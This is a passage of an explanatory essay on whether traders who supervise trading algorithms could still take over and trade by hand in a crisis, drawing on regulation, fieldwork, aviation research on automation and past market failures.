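# Whether traders who supervise algorithms can still trade by hand in a crisis

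## What algorithm supervisors do and what taking over by hand requires

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, currencies and other financial instruments by computer programs that decide at least part of each order. EU law counts trading as algorithmic if the program sets just one detail: whether to trade, when, at what price, in what quantity, or what to do with the order once it is in the market. Professional trading without algorithms is now an exception, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator. Many traders have become algorithm supervisors, who monitor, adjust and stop the programs and seldom place orders themselves.

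A takeover is the moment when a person has to do an algorithm's work because the algorithm has failed or its supervisor has stopped it. The person may then trade by hand, deciding prices and sizes and entering or agreeing the orders by keyboard, telephone or voice. People disagree about whether algorithm supervisors could still do this in a crisis. Some think supervising erodes the skill because traders no longer practise it. Others think supervisors keep or rebuild a market feel, a practised and partly unspoken sense of what prices and orders mean and what is likely to happen next. Still others think a crisis no longer requires trading by hand. No known study measures how well algorithm supervisors trade by hand, so the evidence for all three views is indirect. It comes from interviews, fieldwork at trading firms, other automated occupations such as flying, and past crises.

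### How an automated desk works

A market maker is a firm or person who continuously offers to buy and sell, and earns the difference between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker's program estimates that a share is worth $50.00. It offers to buy at $49.99 and sell at $50.01. Someone sells it 1,000 shares. The market maker now has a position, meaning it owns something whose price may fall, so the program might lower both prices slightly to attract a buyer and discourage more sellers. It then revises its estimate from new data and quotes again, many times a second if necessary.

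The estimate depends on inputs such as the prices of related instruments, and on the weight each input gets. Supervisors adjust those weights. Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra (2012) interviewed fourteen senior people in the business in late 2011 for *Structured interviews of computer-based traders*, a study for the British government. One interviewee called the weights the "secret sauce" that a trader constantly tries to improve.

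The other common job is to execute a large order that somebody else has decided on. An execution algorithm buys or sells a predefined amount according to a user's instructions (Bank for International Settlements, *FX execution algorithms contribute to market functioning but bring new challenges*, 2020). A fund that wants to sell 480,000 shares would push the price down if it offered them all at once, so the algorithm splits this "parent order" into "child orders" of, say, 2,000 shares a minute for four hours. It sends each one, checks how much has sold, and may change the price or try another exchange for the rest. The person supervising it can speed up or slow down the selling.

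### What the supervisor sees and may change

The sociologist Robert Seyfert did fieldwork at firms that trade this way. The traders he describes in *Automation and Affect* follow their own systems, the market and the news on several monitors. When something looks odd, they check whether the order was correct and whether the headlines explain the price. They can then widen the spread, change other settings, raise or lower some order limits, switch off one strategy, or stop quoting altogether. They may not be allowed to override certain protective functions.

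In one of Seyfert's examples, the US government released its monthly jobs figures about 62 seconds late on 6 March 2015. A program built to trade on the release could have started on false assumptions, so a supervisor had to delay it or change its settings. That judgement requires knowing how the program behaves and what the market is waiting for, but not knowing the code, which the trader at the screen may hardly know. Supervision is close to continuous. At some firms, three shifts covered a thirteen-hour day, and traders needed a replacement even to go to lunch.

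The European Commission's *General organisational requirements* (2016), a regulation usually known as RTS 6 and also applied in Britain, requires the trader in charge of an algorithm to monitor it in real time. A risk-control team that does not answer to that trader must monitor it too. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. For automatic checks on orders, ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which are warnings the trader may override, from hard blocks, which stop the order. The trader may not get round a hard block by changing the limit or splitting the order.

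On some desks, the same people trade and write code. *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday?* (Souleles, 2021) draws on four weeks that Souleles spent in 2019 with seven market makers at an American firm, who priced options, argued about which positions to take and also developed code. Supervising algorithms is therefore one end of a range, and a job title is a poor guide to how much someone has traded by hand lately.

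### How much trading is automated

The best recent official figures are for foreign exchange, where turnover averaged $9.5 trillion a day in April 2025, according to BIS's *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (2025). Electronic trading made up 59% of it, virtually the same share as three years earlier, according to BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025). That 59% includes what Lange, in *Cultures of high-frequency trading*, calls electronic "hand" trading, in which a person executes each order with a mouse click. So the share that algorithms handle from start to finish must be lower, but the survey does not give it.

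Voice trading, which includes both direct calls and deals through brokers, still accounts for 38% of foreign exchange turnover, according to Lambert (2025), in *A More Electronic FX Market?*. The electronic share was about 71% for spot trades, which exchange currencies more or less at once, but only about 27% for currency options. People still use voice for large spot trades, which might move the price if they showed on a screen, for contracts with unusual terms, and for small currencies. At one currency manager, Record, traders still dealt by voice in every frontier-market trade and half of emerging-market trades, according to its head of trading, Vurgest (2025), in *Do humans still have a role in institutional FX?*.

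The busiest markets are different. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), from Britain's regulator, the FCA, describes algorithmic firms as a major source of liquidity, meaning that others rely on them to trade with. Many people in the financial industry still trade by hand every day, but they are often not the people who supervise the algorithms, and they may not know the same instruments. For example, a dealer who quotes a frontier currency by telephone may not be able to take over from a failed program that trades shares in large American companies.

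### The five tasks of a takeover

"Taking over" covers at least five jobs that need different abilities: stopping the algorithm, establishing the true position, hedging it, winding it down, and going back to quoting prices by hand. These jobs overlap in practice, and many takeovers end before the trader starts quoting again.

**Stopping the algorithm.** The supervisor has to know what normal behaviour looks like and which program is responsible for abnormal behaviour. The supervisor also has to act fast. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, describe how Knight Capital, an American firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in August 2012, or about $10 million a minute, after dormant code began sending orders. RTS 6 requires a kill function that cancels any or all unexecuted orders at once. Because losses can grow so quickly,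 someone present must have the authority to use it. Stopping is also the most practised of the five tasks. One person interviewed by Beunza and colleagues said that some outside firm his business depended on failed several times a month, and another said that he shuts his models down when market data arrive late. The second trader's model also sells its holdings automatically on a sudden move of two or three per cent.

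**Establishing the true position.** A kill function cancels orders, but it does not undo trades, and after an outage the firm's own screen may be wrong about what it owns. If the screen shows 40,000 shares but 15,000 of them were sold and the confirmations never arrived, a trader who sells 40,000 to close the position ends up short 15,000, which is a bet that the price will fall. To find the true position, the trader has to know how trades are recorded and which record to trust. This should take minutes, because every later decision depends on the position. RTS 6 requires firms to check their own logs against records from exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, and the trader can use those same records. A telephone also helps. One interviewee told Beunza and colleagues that an exchange's status page sometimes crashes during a problem because everybody is looking at it, and another rings the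 exchange. The trader needs access to the records and must be someone the exchange or broker will answer. This is not trading in the usual sense, and a good operations clerk might do it better than a good trader.

**Hedging.** To hedge is to take a second position that should gain if the first one loses. A desk stuck with $2 million of a bank's shares might sell $2 million of futures on a stock index, which protects it against a general fall but not against bad news about that bank. The trader must know which prices usually move together and whether they are doing so today. Options are harder to hedge because the right hedge keeps changing. A desk that has sold options to buy 10,000 shares might need to own 5,000 of them now and 7,000 if the share price rises, and without the pricing program someone has to estimate those numbers. In a fast market, the trader has seconds or minutes to do this.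 The trader also needs a way to reach the market without the broken system, and permission to use it. Under RTS 6, a firm must automatically block orders from a trader who is not cleared for that instrument, so even a skilled share trader cannot hedge with futures without that clearance.

**Winding down** means reducing the position towards zero in an orderly way. A manager quoted by Beunza and colleagues gave this job to his traders, whom he called "anti-traders". It can take minutes or days, and choosing the pace is hard because selling fast moves the price and selling slowly leaves the desk exposed. It helps a good deal to have a feel for how much the market will absorb and contacts who might want the other side. The trader may use a manual order screen, a broker or another execution algorithm that still works. Using an algorithm means winding down without trading by hand. The trader needs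 authority to accept a loss and sometimes to exceed a limit. A firm may release an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked it and a designated person has signed it off.

**Resuming quotation by hand.** This task demands the most of a trader. They must work out a fair price without the program's estimate, offer to buy and sell around it, and revise both prices after each trade. They must also guess whether a seller needs cash or has information they lack. The work is continuous, and other firms' algorithms may still be running and may trade against a price that is a second out of date. A person can manage this for only a few instruments, probably with a much wider spread. They need live data, a screen or telephone line on which to quote, and limits that let them take on new risk rather than only reduce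 it. Traders in voice markets do this routinely, but RTS 6 does not require algorithmic firms to be able to do it. A firm must have some other way to manage its open orders and positions when its systems fail, and after that it may withdraw from the market.

How well a trader does one of these tasks does not show how well they would do the others. Stopping programs every week does not show that a supervisor can quote by hand, and a trader who cannot quote by hand might still wind down a position competently.

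### Whether the skill was learned, has faded, or is permitted

A trader who takes over from an algorithm may do badly for any of three reasons, which can look identical from outside. The trader may never have learned to trade by hand, may have learned but lost the skill, or may have the skill but lack the necessary trading limits, permission or a working screen.

Deskilling, the loss of a skill across an occupation, can happen without any individual getting worse, because the people who had the skill retire and newcomers learn other skills instead. One interviewee told Beunza and colleagues that floor trading took presence and quick calculation, whereas providing prices on a screen takes quantitative skill and technology. A firm that hires for screen trading may not have many people with floor-trading skills. Skill decay is narrower and means that a particular person who once traded well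 by hand now does so less well for lack of use. Showing it would require measuring the same person before and after, or at least comparing people with similar training and different recent practice.

Permission is easier to check because it is mostly a matter of records, though these are not always in order. When the FCA reviewed ten trading firms in 2025, it found that some lists of algorithms left out who was approved to operate each one. Those records cover running algorithms, but a firm with gaps in them may well also be unsure who is permitted to trade by hand.

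A trader who never learned to trade by hand needs teaching, one whose skill has faded needs practice, and one who is locked out needs the firm to change its systems before the crisis starts. The staffing rules in RTS 6 require firms to train their staff continuously and evaluate their skills, but the knowledge they list covers the trading systems, how to monitor and test them, the firm's strategies, and its legal duties. A firm could apparently meet those requirements with supervisors who had never made a price by hand, provided its back-up plan for open positions used another method, such as calling a broker.

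## The case that supervising erodes the skill to take over

The idea that people lose a skill by supervising a machine is much older than algorithmic trading. Its classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from flying. These operators used to control a process by hand, but now they watch a computer control it and step in if it fails. Bainbridge argued that only someone who still controls the process by hand could do that job properly.

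Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, applied her argument to high-frequency trading, in which programs often hold a position for a fraction of a second. They thought the traders' skills were probably out of date, partly because they lacked practice and partly because trading had spread across many exchanges. They inferred this from her theory and did not measure traders' skills.

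### The work that remains

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. Bainbridge described what is left as an arbitrary collection of tasks that may come with little support. Designers tend to automate the easy tasks first, so the remaining work is harder on average and beginners have fewer easy tasks to learn on.

Currency desks, which still use voice for large and unusual trades, seem to divide the work roughly this way. According to The Finance Hive's *The Electronification Journey* (2025), an account of a meeting of firms that buy and sell currencies through banks, traders automate trades of up to 70 million in some currency pairs but only up to about 40 million in others. A newcomer could once have made a cheap mistake on a trade of two million, but that trade would presumably now be automated. People also handle the exceptions. At Record,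 Vurgest reports, a supposedly automatic pricing system rejects a trade for some credit reason every day, and a person has to sort it out.

Automation can also hide a problem until a person has to take over. Bainbridge warned that automatic control may keep compensating for a fault until the fault is beyond control. Suppose a market maker's program values one bank's shares slightly too high. It keeps buying more of them than it sells and hedges the excess with index futures, so the desk's overall exposure looks flat. By the time somebody stops the program, the desk may own $10 million of the shares, and the supervisor has to work out why.

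A supervisor may not know enough about the system to take over. An executive at an electronic market maker told Beunza and colleagues that each researcher at his firm knew only the signals he had built himself, and that only one or two people could see how everything fitted together. The firm arranged it this way so that researchers who left could not copy its strategy elsewhere, but this also means that very few people could diagnose a failure of the whole system.

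### How practice disappears

Some of the skill Bainbridge described is hand-eye skill, the practised scanning and control of a process. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few actions and it settles smoothly, whereas a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. Bainbridge argued that without practice people lose above all their judgement of how much to do and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner again. She cited studies for the difference between experts and beginners, but none for the experts' decline, which she treated as common knowledge.

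Trading depends more on cognitive skill, which means keeping track of the situation, recalling what comes next and diagnosing faults. For these skills, she argues that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they acquire a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result. If they learn it in a classroom without practical exercises, they will probably not understand or remember much of it.

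Suppose a supervisor has to sell 100,000 shares by hand. Someone who did this every week might know that the market can absorb about 2,000 a minute. The supervisor is out of practice and sells 10,000 at once, and the price drops from $50.00 to $49.80. The supervisor can't easily tell whether the order was too big, in which case it is best to wait for the price to recover, or bad news is arriving, in which case it is best to sell faster. Bainbridge's out-of-practice operators similarly struggle to tell a fault in the process from the effect of their own clumsy correction.

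Even traders who want to practise may find it hard. In January, Lambert, a former currency dealer, complained in his column *The Last Look…* (2026) that machines run the risk at most banks and hold it for seconds or perhaps a few minutes. The banks do this by internalisation, which means offsetting one client's purchase against another client's sale. A year earlier, a manual trader had told him that he saw attractive positions come in and wanted to take them, but the machine offset them first (Lambert, 2025). Lambert was mostly complaining about lost profits, but the same arrangement must also leave dealers with little experience of holding a position for an afternoon.

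Traders may be getting less practice in difficult markets too. According to Bloomberg's *Traders Blame ‘Insane’ Tech Advancements for Quiet FX Markets* (2025), some people at an industry gathering in Barcelona thought electronic trading might be ending long, wild swings in currencies. If they are right, supervisors will see fewer of the days that most resemble a crisis.

### The moment of takeover

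An operator usually takes over because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and is likely to have neither.

Taking over is hard partly because an operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process, including what it will probably do next, and that picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A trader whose program has failed doesn't have that time. If the desk is stuck with $20 million of shares and the market falls by one per cent in 15 minutes, the desk loses $200,000 while the trader is still getting a feel for the market.

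The failure may also take away the tools the supervisor used to follow the market. Foresight's *Impersonal efficiency and the dangers of a fully automated securities exchange* (2011), a review for the British government, describes a London market maker whose algorithms worked from a simulation of the market. If an exchange was slow to confirm a cancellation, the firm's software calculated the probability that the request had arrived, and the algorithms traded on that basis. A supervisor who took over without this software would have to guess whether the order was still active.

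A supervisor could in principle avoid some of this by watching closely all along, but Bainbridge thought that was impossible, since even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Baxter and Cartlidge made the same point about traders, and added that a trading system could make tens of thousands of trades in the fifth of a second or so that a person needs to react to a light or a sound. They also described a laboratory market that Cartlidge had helped to run in 2012, in which people traded alongside programs. A bug made the programs trade at prices far from the market's natural level, but nobody noticed at the time, and the researchers found it only through extensive analysis afterwards. The people in that experiment were there to trade, not to supervise, so it is weak evidence about supervisors. The half-hour limit may not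 apply well to traders either, because prices on a trading screen change all the time.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown, rather than a human takeover, for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. She worried mainly about processes that someone has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A trading desk is somewhere in between, because a kill function cancels its unfilled orders but leaves its position open.

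### Veterans and recruits

Skill decay can affect only traders who worked by hand before they became supervisors, because recruits who have supervised from the start never had the skill to lose. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a similar concern about automated plants, that they were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

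As veterans retire, recruits make up a larger share of the desk. Suppose eight of a desk's ten supervisors once traded by hand, and each year one of them retires and the firm hires someone who has only ever supervised. After four years the veterans will be a minority, even if none of them has got any worse. The firm may not notice, because as long as a few veterans remain, they can deal with emergencies. It could therefore get through several crises without trouble and then do badly in the next one.

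How far this has gone depends on the market, and there is no single date after which recruits stopped learning to trade by hand. The London Stock Exchange introduced its electronic order book in 1997, so a dealer who joined at 22 the year before is now 52. Many people who started later will have traded by keyboard, and in voice markets newcomers still learn to trade with other people.

Whole firms can be in the recruits' position. A large firm told Beunza and colleagues that it supplied its algorithms to smaller brokers that could not keep up with the technology. The researchers thought this could be dangerous because the brokers might lack the unspoken knowledge needed to use the algorithms well.

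There may also be fewer jobs in which to learn to trade by hand. One executive quoted in the Risk.net article *AI could shrink trader roles* wondered whether firms would soon want to replace ten traders with eight AI agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager to supervise them, which would leave the desk with no human traders.

### The broker in the Foresight interviews

The most direct statement that traders are losing their skill comes from interviews that Beunza and colleagues conducted for Foresight, the government project that also commissioned the review of automated exchanges. They approached more than 60 people and interviewed 14. Interviewee 12 argued that the move from trading to adjusting programs was de-skilling traders, and that they were gradually losing the instincts and tacit knowledge they had developed on trading floors.

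This is one man's opinion, which the study paraphrases in a single sentence. He was a senior manager at an American agency broker, a firm that trades on behalf of clients, and the only respondent from outside computer-based trading. The researchers had included him for contrast. He had a commercial reason to think well of the older skills, and he was describing work his own firm did not do. The researchers interviewed people only once and did not watch them trade, so they could not have seen anybody's skill decline. They also remarked that an automated market might no longer need such expertise.

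Interviewee 12 also made a claim that would be easier to check. He said that traditional agency brokers had laid off the staff on their desks, and that knowledge of how to trade particular sectors had gone with them. He added that computer-based traders would trade only the 200 or so most popular shares. If he was right, this expertise was lost through layoffs, and a supervisor trying to sell shares in a small chemicals company might have no specialist to ring who knew the likely buyers.

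No known ethnography since then reports that supervisors have lost the ability to trade by hand. A group that included Souleles conducted 184 interviews, mostly in Chicago, New York, London and Amsterdam, to learn how automation had changed markets, but it did not set out to test anyone's trading.

### Complaints from foreign exchange, 2024 to 2026

More recent testimony comes mainly from foreign exchange, much of it reported by Lambert (2024) in *The Last Look…*. He passed on complaints from banks' clients that the staff who looked after them could not explain why a currency had moved, or could do so only hours later. He suspected that technology and "juniorisation", the replacement of experienced staff by junior ones, had weakened the banks' understanding of the market. A hedge fund trader asked him whether even the traders knew what was driving prices, given that they were "up to their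 ears in data". Lambert thought this might be a fair question about traders who merely manage an internalisation system that hardly ever holds a position. But most of the complaints were about staff who deal with clients, and they would not be the ones to take over from an algorithm.

Lambert heard a more relevant complaint about the tariff turmoil of February 2025, that some banks' pricing programs had struggled and there was no human back-up. One client telephoned a bank for a price on a large trade. The bank first offered an algorithm, then took so long to quote that the client blamed the dealers' lack of skill. Lambert doubted this explanation, although he did not know the circumstances. He thought dealers in general lacked the risk limits and freedom to act. Doherty (2025), a business psychologist, repeated the complaint on the same site a few days later in *Beyond Automation*, but she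 took it from Lambert's column and wrote mostly about communication and leadership.

In September 2026, Lambert wrote in *The Last Look…* that currency markets still had a generation who grew up in a "semi-manual world" and understood risk. He expected trouble to start when that generation disappeared, and wanted firms to give newcomers hands-on experience before then. Lambert was mainly predicting a loss of skill, whereas Interviewee 12 had said in 2011 that one was already under way in shares.

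Lambert illustrated the value of such experience with a story about the 2016 Brexit referendum. When the result from Sunderland suggested that Britain might leave the EU, a hedge fund trader with about two decades' experience immediately sold pounds at around $1.48 or $1.49. Another fund's model sold only a little at first and built up its position at around $1.43 or $1.44. On £10 million, a five-cent difference is worth $500,000. The story shows how much market feel can earn when the trader is right. But Lambert was recalling it ten years later, the model also made money, and an experienced trader who guesses wrong can lose just as quickly.

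Others worry about AI's effect on thinking in general. Chris Churchman, a partner at Goldman Sachs, warned of "cognitive atrophy" if people hand their reasoning over to AI models, according to HCAMag's *Goldman Sachs partner unveils 'real danger' in working with AI*. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* describes an experiment in which people who relied totally on AI got worse at solving problems themselves. A short experiment cannot show how years of supervising affect an experienced trader, who still has to make some decisions.

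Lambert is sometimes optimistic. When a currency salesman retired after more than 50 years, Lambert predicted in *The Last Look…* (2026) that the next generation would produce people just as good, although he was talking about looking after clients.

### What the view predicts

If supervising does erode the skill, evidence from aviation and from past market crises should show some of the following:

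- Veterans who have stopped trading by hand do it worse than they used to, and worse than similar people who still practise. The longer they have gone without practice, the worse they do.
- Recruits who have only ever supervised do worse still.
- Supervisors remain good at stopping a program, which some of them do often, and are worst at quoting prices by hand, which they hardly ever do.
- Desks whose systems rarely fail cope worse with a failure than desks whose systems fail often. Bainbridge called this "perhaps the final irony": frequent alarms give operators practice, so the most successful automation may need the most training.
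- The loss is smaller in markets where people still trade by voice.

A trader who takes over slowly or clumsily may have lacked limits or a working screen, so a poor takeover would not by itself confirm that supervising erodes skill. The fairest test would give supervisors and practised traders the same limits and information. If supervisors who had not traded by hand for years did just as well, the view would be wrong. If they did badly at first but recovered after an hour or two on a simulator, the view would be right about these veterans, but the loss of skill would be much less worrying.

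## The case that supervisors keep or rebuild a feel for the market

Sociologists who have spent time on automated trading desks describe a busier job than Bainbridge had in mind. Seyfert, who makes the fullest case, visited 25 companies in Europe, North America and Asia between 2014 and 2016. He talked to about 50 people, most of them at small and medium-sized firms that traded their own money at high speed. He adopted Bainbridge's point that a more advanced system may depend more on its operator, and concluded that automation ties traders more closely to their machines.

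If Seyfert is right, supervising algorithms might preserve a veteran's feel for the market or let a recruit develop one. But he did not claim that supervisors could trade by hand, and no known fieldwork on these desks has tested whether they could take over from the algorithms.

### A demanding job

Seyfert found very few programs that ran with little or no human attention. They used simple strategies or, in the one case he saw himself, traded in a slow market. Someone was always watching the other programs, which made interviews hard to arrange. When one head of trade talked to him over lunch, the traders became more and more irritated as their own lunch break shrank.

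Seyfert argues that these traders had to know what kind of market an algorithm was made for, and notice when the market had changed, to adjust the algorithm or switch it off at the right time. One of them explained why firms do not automate this work too. He said models were useful for the standard 95% of situations, but a firm could spend 80% of its time on the last 1%. He also thought a fully automated desk would miss the rare extreme event that could ruin it. He wanted to be in the market at such times, because other people panic and prices overshoot.

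Another trader said that the person running the system occasionally trades by hand, when the market offers more volume than the system can absorb. This is the best evidence in the fieldwork that supervisors keep some practice, but it is a single remark, and he did not say how often it happens. A supervisor who traded by hand twice a week would make about 100 such trades a year. All of them would be made with the system still running and at moments that looked attractive, whereas a supervisor can't choose the moment of a takeover.

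### Screens, doorbells and steam engines

Seyfert was especially interested in how supervisors use their senses. At some firms the monitors curve around the trader, who scans the windows in a regular order. Sounds interrupt the scan when something important happens on a screen the trader has just checked. At one firm a doorbell might mean a small trade, a steam engine a large one, and a siren an order the system had submitted and immediately cancelled. Another firm had used animal noises until the traders complained that it was like working in a zoo.

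People learned to follow the firm's trading by ear. One head of trade had no trading screens in front of him but could hear the desk from his office, and on a slow day he pointed out to Seyfert how quiet it was. When an algorithm sold about 1,500 contracts during a later interview, he recognised the sound, jumped up and went to check the trade with the person at the screen.

Such sounds partly answer Bainbridge's doubt that anyone can watch a quiet display for more than half an hour, because they reach a person who is looking elsewhere. But not every firm has them, and some supervisors are less alert. In *Markets, Bodies, Rhythms*, Borch, Bondo Hansen and Lange (2015) reported that it was not uncommon for night traders to fall asleep on their shift. They interviewed 22 current or former high-frequency traders and more than 40 other people in the business, and followed one Wall Street firm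 for six weeks.

### A feel for the system or a feel for the market

A feel for the system does not guarantee a feel for the market, though a person can have both. The head of trade who jumped up had a feel for the system, because he knew what his firm's programs normally did and noticed when they did something big. Someone with a feel for the market might have known whether other traders could absorb 1,500 lots without the price falling.

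Research by Borch, Lange and Bondo Hansen suggests that some supervisors have more of a feel for their algorithms than for the market. The three describe a trader who hardly looked at the screens showing the prices at which people were offering to buy and sell. He watched six other screens, which showed his algorithms, their code and various graphs. People in the trading rooms talked about code and software but rarely about what the market was doing. Borch and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders attune themselves to their algorithms, and to the market only indirectly.

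They contrasted this with the trading pits of Chicago, where traders stood close together and read one another's faces and gestures. One of their sources was Frank Norris's 1903 novel *The Pit*, in which a broker's clerk sells small lots of wheat to test the market before he sells 100,000 bushels. The scene is a fair description of the judgement needed to wind down a large position.

A supervisor can still learn about the market through the program. "You read the market by active participation", one trader told Borch and colleagues, meaning that a firm learns from what happens to its own orders. Suppose a market maker's program normally buys a share about 500 times an hour and sells it about as often. One morning, it buys 900 times in an hour and sells only 100 times. A supervisor who notices this has learned that a lot of people want to sell, perhaps before the reason is in the news. Another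 trader said that his firm might switch to a different algorithm if it felt that someone was anticipating its next move. People who trade by hand make the same kind of judgement about their rivals.

But this information arrives through the program, so once somebody stops it, there are no more trades to read. The supervisor may remember that sellers outnumbered buyers ten minutes ago, but must find out some other way whether they still do.

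In *Distributed seeing*, Willems and Hafermalz (2021) studied sports trading, the business of setting and adjusting betting odds. They found that traders and algorithms each had an incomplete view of the market, and that people had to do "mending work" to hold these partial views together. A person might notice that a player is limping, for example, while an algorithm tracks hundreds of matches at once. This supports the idea that people who work with algorithms keep using their own judgement, but it also implies that a trader without the algorithm would see less of the market.

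Seyfert's traders seem to have paid more attention to the market than the traders Borch and colleagues observed, possibly because they traded different things. The trader who told Seyfert about widening spreads was worried about takeover bids and rumours, which can change the value of a single company's shares in seconds. The American traders in the other study dealt in futures. They withdrew their offers to buy and sell a few times a day, when governments published important economic figures, and came back later. They had less reason to interpret the news, and they were out of the market when interpreting it was hardest.

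### Learning not to interfere

Borch and Lange (2017), in *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity*, drew on interviews, observation and how-to books. They found that high-frequency traders struggle to keep their emotions from interfering with their algorithms, and that they use self-discipline techniques to limit their emotional attachment.

Seyfert mentions strategies that lose a little in normal times and are supposed to make it all back during rare events. If such a strategy loses $2,000 a day and makes $100,000 once every couple of months, the supervisor has to sit through weeks of losses without switching it off, which can be hard. Seyfert thinks Borch and Lange put too much weight on emotional control, and that traders also become absorbed in their systems in ways the how-to books do not mention.

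Composure and the ability to accept a loss would be useful when a supervisor has to take over from the program. But a supervisor who has spent years learning to trust the program over a hunch has had little chance to find out whether the hunches were any good, while someone who trades by hand finds out every day.

### How well supervisors know the system

Even the feel for the system has limits. For *Organizational Ignorance*, Lange (2016) studied five high-frequency firms and conducted 82 interviews. Traders kept telling her they did not know, and she suspected them of hiding something until a lawyer who worked for such firms told her that they might really not know. Many firms divide a strategy among people who each see only a part, like the electronic market maker whose researchers knew only their own signals. One trader said he knew in theory what should be in his program but could not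 have coded it.

This weakens Seyfert's case less than it might seem, because supervisors can learn how a program behaves without reading its code. More worryingly, a partner at a firm that provides technology to such traders told Lange that in some cases the head of trading knew which products an algorithm traded but not what it was doing.

Machine learning may make this worse. In another article, drawing on 213 interviews, Borch found that people who use certain machine-learning systems lack insight into how and why the systems produce their trading rules. He thought the risks were greatest when market conditions change dramatically, which is also when supervisors are most likely to have to take over.

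Some of what supervisors know is of no use when trading by hand. Lange found that high-frequency trading depends less on forecasting prices than on getting orders to the front of the queue. A supervisor may know a great deal about how to do that, but nobody is fast enough to do it by hand. According to Borch and colleagues, data can travel from Chicago to New York and back in about 8 milliseconds, while a blink takes 300 to 400.

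Lange worked on three of these studies, which appear to share some fieldwork, so they should not count as three independent findings. In *On studying algorithms ethnographically*, Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert themselves call algorithms "objects of ignorance" that jeopardize the usual methods of ethnography. A visitor can see that a trader is absorbed in the screens but can't easily tell how well the trader understands them.

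### Which takeover tasks supervisors rehearse

The activities that the fieldworkers saw or heard about would prepare a supervisor much better for some parts of taking over from an algorithm than for others. The matches below are inferences that nobody has tested.

| What supervisors do | Takeover task it rehearses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the system by sight and sound | Stopping the algorithm | Judging the market after the program has stopped |
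| Switch off a strategy, or withdraw quotes before economic news | Stopping the algorithm | Dealing with the position that remains |
| Look for news that explains an odd price | Hedging and quoting by hand, in part | Turning the explanation into a price and a size |
| Widen the spread | Quoting by hand, in part | Working out the price in the middle |
| Occasionally trade by hand | Hedging and winding down | Doing it under pressure and without the system |

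Widening the spread gives a supervisor partial practice. Suppose a program quotes $49.99 and $50.01, and a supervisor who has heard a rumour widens this to $49.95 and $50.05. The supervisor has decided how much protection the firm needs, which is a trading judgement. But the program still estimates the value, $50.00, and revises that estimate after every trade, which someone quoting by hand would also have to do.

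Some of the supervisors Seyfert studied quote individual shares, read the news all day and sometimes place an order themselves, so they have probably kept or acquired some feel for the market. The case is much weaker for someone who watches a futures program for faults and seldom looks at prices.

The activities in the table give supervisors little practice at establishing the true position, because on an ordinary day the system displays it. Min and Borch describe a case from February 2017, when a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables through which Tyler Capital, a London firm, monitored its machine-learning system. The system kept trading because its server was in the exchange's data centre in Illinois. The head of trading turned to a slower monitoring tool provided by the exchange, decided it was not good enough, and used the kill switch. This took almost 30 minutes. When the connection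 came back about twelve hours later, the staff checked every order with extra care.

Tyler Capital stopped its algorithm and reconciled its orders, and in Min and Borch's account nobody traded by hand. The firm could still see its trading through the slower tool, but it preferred to leave the market. The firm was unusually careful and nothing had gone wrong with the trading itself, so its slow response may not be typical. The following year, Tyler Capital hired a law firm to help it simulate a catastrophic failure and then cross-examine it as a regulator would. The exercise tested the trading system and Tyler Capital's ability to explain itself, but apparently not anyone's ability to trade out of trouble.

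The former chief technology officer of a large high-frequency trading firm told his interviewer that he sometimes shut the system down without warning. He wanted to see whether the staff reacted fast enough, and to teach new recruits to cope without punching their screens or yelling at colleagues. This is the closest thing in this research to a drill in taking over from the algorithms, but Borch and colleagues do not report how well the staff did, or whether anyone tried to trade while the system was down.

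## The case that hand trading is no longer the skill a crisis needs

Tyler Capital got through its cable failure by leaving the market, and nobody had to trade by hand. If leaving is usually the right response when an algorithm fails, it may not matter much whether supervisors can still trade by hand.

Interviewee 4, the manager at an electronic market maker who told Beunza and colleagues about his "anti-traders", states this view most clearly. His firm's systems were generally fully automated. He called the traders "anti-traders" because their job was to wind down the position if the market behaved strangely or something broke, until the firm had worked out what was going on. Beunza and colleagues concluded that such a trader's key decision is whether to keep the algorithm in the market or pull it out.

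A manager at a quantitative hedge fund, Interviewee 8, seemed to think about crises the same way. He kept in touch with friends at banks and wanted to know whether other people were still trading, and how much. He "couldn't care less about the direction of trading", which would matter a great deal to someone quoting prices by hand.

Interviewee 5's fund did not need a trader to get out, because its model sold automatically after a sudden price move. The model could not read the news that might explain the move, so its forecasts were no longer reliable. "When you don't know, you stay out", he said.

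These are managers' descriptions of their own firms, and nobody checked them against a real crisis. Interviewee 4 also said that volatility helped his business by bringing more volume. His anti-traders presumably did not leave whenever prices moved sharply, since the firm would have missed some of its best days.

### Too many prices for too few people

The other argument for leaving is that even the most skilled people cannot do an algorithm's job by hand. A paper for the Foresight project described humans as "too bandwidth-limited, and too slow" to compete with coming technology, in a passage that the broker Themis Trading quoted on its blog.

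To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a desk's pricing program fails and four traders have to quote 400 stocks by hand, 100 each. A trader needs 12 seconds to reprice one stock, which means looking at related prices, deciding, and typing in a price to buy and a price to sell. Each trader also makes one trade a minute and takes 5 seconds to record it and check the position, which leaves 55 seconds a minute for repricing. Repricing 100 stocks takes 1,200 seconds of work, so a full round lasts about 22 minutes. Quotes therefore range from new to about 22 minutes old, and their average age is about 11 minutes.

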